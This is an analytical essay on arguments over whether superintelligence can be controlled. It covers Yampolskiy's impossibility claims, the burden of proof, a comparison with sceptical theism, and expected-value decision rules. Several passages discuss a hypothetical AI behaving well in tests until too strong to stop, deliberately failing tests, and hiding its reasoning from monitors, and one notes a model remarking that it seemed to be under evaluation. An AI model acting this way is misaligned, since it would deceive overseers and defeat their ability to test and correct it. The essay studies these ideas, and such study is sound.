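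People can decide not to build a superintelligence without understanding how it would think, but they still have to recognise which projects to stop. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI. He thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since a better design can do more with the same chips. A limit that is safe today could become too high, and governments would have to keep lowering it while companies and rival states had reasons to exceed it.

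## If people cannot understand a superintelligence, what may they conclude about it?

A government that bans superintelligence acts on a belief about something nobody has seen and, according to the pessimist, nobody could understand. A critic may object that the pessimist's case is self-defeating, because if people can know nothing about a superintelligence, they cannot know that it will escape their control. For all they know, it might follow every instruction or switch itself off.

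In an essay for Nautilus, Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy write that people can't know what it means to be a billion times more intelligent than a human, just as an ant has no idea what it is like to have a mind like Einstein's. They then predict that the best people can hope for is benign neglect. But if people understand a superintelligence as little as an ant understands Einstein, they have no basis for predicting how it would treat them.

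### Partial ignorance

The objection works against a pessimist who claims total ignorance, but he can claim much less ignorance than that. A person playing Deep Blue doesn't know its next move but knows he will probably lose. In the same way, a pessimist can consistently say that a superintelligence would be very capable and would find energy and materials useful, but that nobody can tell what it would use them for. He then has to support each prediction of harm with something he claims to know, and can't support it by saying that such a mind is beyond us.

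People who cannot understand a superintelligence can also settle for a weaker conclusion, that control cannot be assured. Their ignorance supports this much better than it supports the claim that control will fail. Similarly, someone who comes to an old bridge in thick fog cannot be sure that it will hold, but has not learned that it will collapse. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning of the weaker kind from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel said that showing an ability to prevent a critical incident today gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

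*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an interview in which Yampolskiy does not separate the claim that permanent control is impossible from the weaker claim that it would be very hard to guarantee. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. But physicists reject perpetual motion because the conservation of energy applies to every machine. Nobody has found a law that every complex program must eventually fail catastrophically, and most bugs are harmless. His comparison shows only that a guarantee would be very hard to get.

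### The comparison with sceptical theism

Philosophers of religion have argued over a similar appeal to ignorance for decades. Suppose a deer dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say that people know too little about the goods and evils that exist, and how they are connected, to judge whether God had a reason. (*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that even rapid progress in AI will not rescue the argument against God from this reply.)

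In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) noticed the same argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, a scenario he called the treacherous turn. So people cannot infer from a system's good behavior that it is benign, since it may have plans they cannot see.

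Critics argue that this reasoning leaves sceptical theists unable to tell whether they should prevent suffering. Suppose a walker in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Obviously she should help. But if she believes that terrible suffering may serve a good she cannot conceive of, then for all she knows, helping will prevent that good. The philosopher Lovering argued more broadly that every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would do, so people who cannot tell what God would do cannot use those arguments. This closely resembles the self-defeat objection.

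Danaher found practical problems in the AI case as well. Bostrom had accepted that an AI might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities, and might disguise its thinking if it suspected people were monitoring it. If so, a system that seems stupid isn't necessarily harmless. Danaher pointed out that Google's self-driving car, or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might already have become dangerous and be waiting to act. People couldn't rely on the benefits of AI either, because a system that helped them for years might still be harming them in the long run.

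Danaher saw two ways to respond. People could find these suspicions absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the idea of the treacherous turn. He compared the idea to Hume's argument that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, an argument everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. Or people could take the suspicions seriously, in which case they should worry more than Bostrom did and shut down all AI research. Danaher did not choose between these responses, but asked researchers to settle how likely a scenario must be before they take it seriously.

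Unlike the sun in Hume's example, an AI that wants to be released has a reason to behave well in tests, whatever it would do afterwards. This worry is more than a bare possibility, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. By contrast, nothing suggested that Watson knew it was on a quiz show. People can therefore be more suspicious of some systems than others, and they need not be paralyzed by treating every possibility as equally serious.

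Detecting deception becomes harder as systems improve, because an AI that could hide every sign of it would look as innocent as Watson. The AI would probably have been worse at hiding at an earlier stage, when people might have caught it. Bostrom thought that stage could be very short.

### One counterexample

Yudkowsky criticised a different overstatement, that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint. This claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. A system with only a hundred yes-or-no design choices has about 10^30 possible designs, and nobody has examined more than a handful.

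A claim about every superintelligence can still be true, and it could be proved without examining each one, just as one line of reasoning shows that none of the infinitely many even numbers above two is prime. To prove that control is impossible, someone would have to find a property that every superintelligence must have and that rules out control. Yampolskiy's candidate is that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform." Taken literally, the second half is false, since AlphaZero considers only legal moves and still plays better chess than any human. He also argues that friendliness would limit an AI's performance. It may, but a superintelligence could lose some ability and remain far more capable than people.

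He also argues that a controller must be at least as intelligent as the system it controls. People would then need to control one superintelligence before they could control any, which is a regress. The argument would be decisive if its premise were true, but the two sides disagree about that very premise, namely whether a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one.

Yudkowsky's objection has limits too. The human minds he cited as kind are not superintelligent and do not rewrite their own code. Even if a good design exists, people might not find it in time, just as a burglar with one guess at a safe's ten-digit combination has a one in ten billion chance of opening it.

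Yudkowsky's later pessimism is of this kind. In a 2022 essay for MIRI, he wrote that he was not claiming anything was "impossible in principle". He thought people could probably build a superintelligence with the right goals in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice, but he expected them to fail without it.

### Who has to prove what

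Yampolskiy answers that whoever wants to build the system must first show that control is possible. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and nobody has done this for control. He would like the proof to include a working method. He also says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible in theory could definitively refute him.

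His answer sets one burden of proof for what to believe and another for what to do. For belief, anyone who says that control is possible should give reasons, and so should anyone who says that it is impossible. If neither has a proof, the question stays open. Nobody had proved Fermat's last theorem in 1990, but that was no reason to think it false. Likewise, the lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled does not support Yampolskiy's claim that no controllable design exists.

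He has a much better case on the second. Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to the precautionary principle, which requires proof that a new technology is safe before anyone releases it. They say that companies should have to show that their AI is safe, rather than the public having to show that it is dangerous. This seems fair because the company chooses to take the risk, other people bear most of it, and the company holds most of the evidence.

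Another reason to ask for proof in advance is that activating a superintelligence too early might be irreversible. Many people who expect superintelligence to be dangerous hold this view, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises by saying that nobody could ever regain control of the system or change its goals. Inventors usually show that something is possible by doing it. The Wright brothers needed no theorem about flight, and if they had crashed, somebody else could have tried again.

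The proof need not be absolute. Regulators, for example, approve medicines that they know will harm a few patients. Hunt and Yampolskiy reject any probabilistic standard for superintelligence, although Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quoted, without objecting, a suggestion that probabilistic assurance might be the realistic route. If no probability is high enough, no company can meet the burden of proof, and the demand for proof amounts to a permanent ban, which may be the right policy but needs a separate defence.

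### Would a wiser mind be kinder?

Some optimists think people can infer that a superintelligence would be kinder than they are because it would be wiser. Hunt and Yampolskiy attribute the remark that "AI is intrinsically good" to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls once believing something similar, that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman intelligence), it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost."

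Danaher has some sympathy for the inference. If there are objective moral truths, he suggests, a more intelligent mind is more likely to discover them and act on them. He adds that the philosopher Richard Swinburne similarly argued that an all-knowing God might have to be perfectly good.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. It is the usual reply to the hopeful inference that a superintelligence will want to do what is right because it knows what is right. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might know every moral truth and understand why people objected to its plans, and use that knowledge to stop them from interfering.

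Suppose people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The critic Richard Loosemore finds such examples absurd because, in his view, anything that misunderstood its instructions so badly would not be superintelligent. His objection is good if the AI is trying to do what its makers meant. But if its goal is pleasure as its program defines it, the AI could choose the drip without misunderstanding anything.

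However, the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It means that a superintelligence need not be kind, but the first one still could be, depending on how people build it. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue from history that stronger creatures usually crush or subjugate weaker ones. But those creatures evolved to compete for food and territory, and a machine may lack those motives just as it may lack human kindness.

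The hopeful inference also leads to a problem like the walker's paralysis. People who trusted a superintelligence because it was wiser than them could excuse anything it did, however cruel it seemed, by supposing it had reasons beyond their understanding. They would then have no way to notice if they were wrong to trust it.

### Choosing with an unknown probability

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that much of the risk from AI comes from people being unable to predict what the risk is. Ignorance makes it harder to prepare a defence, but it also means that things might go better than people expect. Whether this ignorance is a reason for caution depends on how much people could lose and how much they could gain.

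Take some invented figures. Building a superintelligence and keeping control of it is worth 100, losing control is worth −1,000, and not building is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of keeping control, the expected value of building is

100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000.

The expected value is positive only if *p* is greater than 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. A company that was 85% sure of keeping control should not build the AI, because the expected value would be −65. With these figures, a pessimist only has to show that nobody has good grounds for putting the probability of control above 0.91. He does not have to show that control is likely to fail.

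Now suppose people know only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.99. The expected value of building could then be anything from −450 to 89, and different rules give different advice:

| Rule | How it works | Advice here |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Choose a single best estimate of *p* and calculate | Depends on the estimate. At the midpoint, 0.745, building is worth −180.5, so don't build |
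| Worst case | Judge each option at its least favourable probability | −450 is worse than 0, so don't build |
| Maximality | Reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Rejects neither |

The expected-value rule always gives an answer, but people may have little reason for the estimate they put into it. The midpoint is no better supported than 0.95, which would give building an expected value of 45. The worst-case rule avoids choosing an estimate, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the lowest probability in the range. A stricter version uses only the worst outcome, the −1,000, and would forbid building even if *p* were 0.9999. Hunt and Yampolskiy's refusal to accept any probability comes close to this version.

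Under maximality, people may choose either option, but this doesn't mean the options are equally good. If they were, any small bonus for building would make building better. A bonus of 10 only moves the range to between −440 and 99, so people may still choose either.

This kind of indecision matters in recent work on unawareness, which is when people cannot list the possibilities that bear on a choice. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people understand the long-run effects of their actions too poorly to say which options are better for the world as a whole. *The Learning Trap* replies to him with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code, and the software engineer who submitted it to a competition reproduced the results.

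In the first simulation, agents could repeatedly choose one of ten projects of unknown value or do nothing. One agent did nothing whenever it could not compare its options. In 300 runs it never acted, so it never learned anything. Another agent had the same beliefs but picked at random among the options it had not ruled out, and it did about as well as an agent with precise estimates. In the second simulation, which involved a single choice and no feedback, acting on a best guess was no better than tossing a coin.

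A third model is closer to the decision about superintelligence. An agent can stay in familiar territory and earn 1 point per step, or explore somewhere new. If the new place is good, the agent earns 2 points per step. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 points once and returns to familiar territory. Over ten steps, exploring is better only if the chance that the new place is good is above 0.84, but over 500 steps a chance of 0.09 is enough. So an agent with 500 steps that knows only that the chance is between 0.15 and 0.9 should explore, because exploring is better throughout that range.

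But this agent can always go home. If a bad place also ended all its future earnings, the chance of a good place would have to be above 0.52 for exploring to be better over 500 steps, and above one half over any number of steps. If the agent knew only that the chance was between 0.15 and 0.9, it could no longer conclude that exploring was better. The model therefore supports experimenting with systems that people can still switch off, but gives little support for activating one that they might not be able to stop.

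DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended doing nothing, since people can have other reasons to act when they have no impartial ones left. He also objected that someone who discovers new considerations may still be missing the one that would reverse the verdict, and that nobody knows how many steps there will be.

Research on control could face the same problem, but it could be useful without explaining everything about a superintelligence. If it showed that *p* was between 0.95 and 0.99, building would be worth between 45 and 89 and would be the right choice under all three rules in the table. With *p* between 0.5 and 0.9, building would be worth −10 at best, so it would be the wrong choice under all three.

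The other figures are just as uncertain. If losing control is worth −10,000, building has a slightly negative expected value even when *p* is 0.99. Not building may also be worth less than 0 because, as *Who Can Say No?* points out, each company can slow its own work but not the others'. If a company expects a more careless rival to build in its place, at an expected value of −200, it should build if its own chance of keeping control is above about 0.73. Its rivals may think the same about it. A government that could stop all of them at once would again be choosing between building and 0, and would need the chance of keeping control to be above 0.91.
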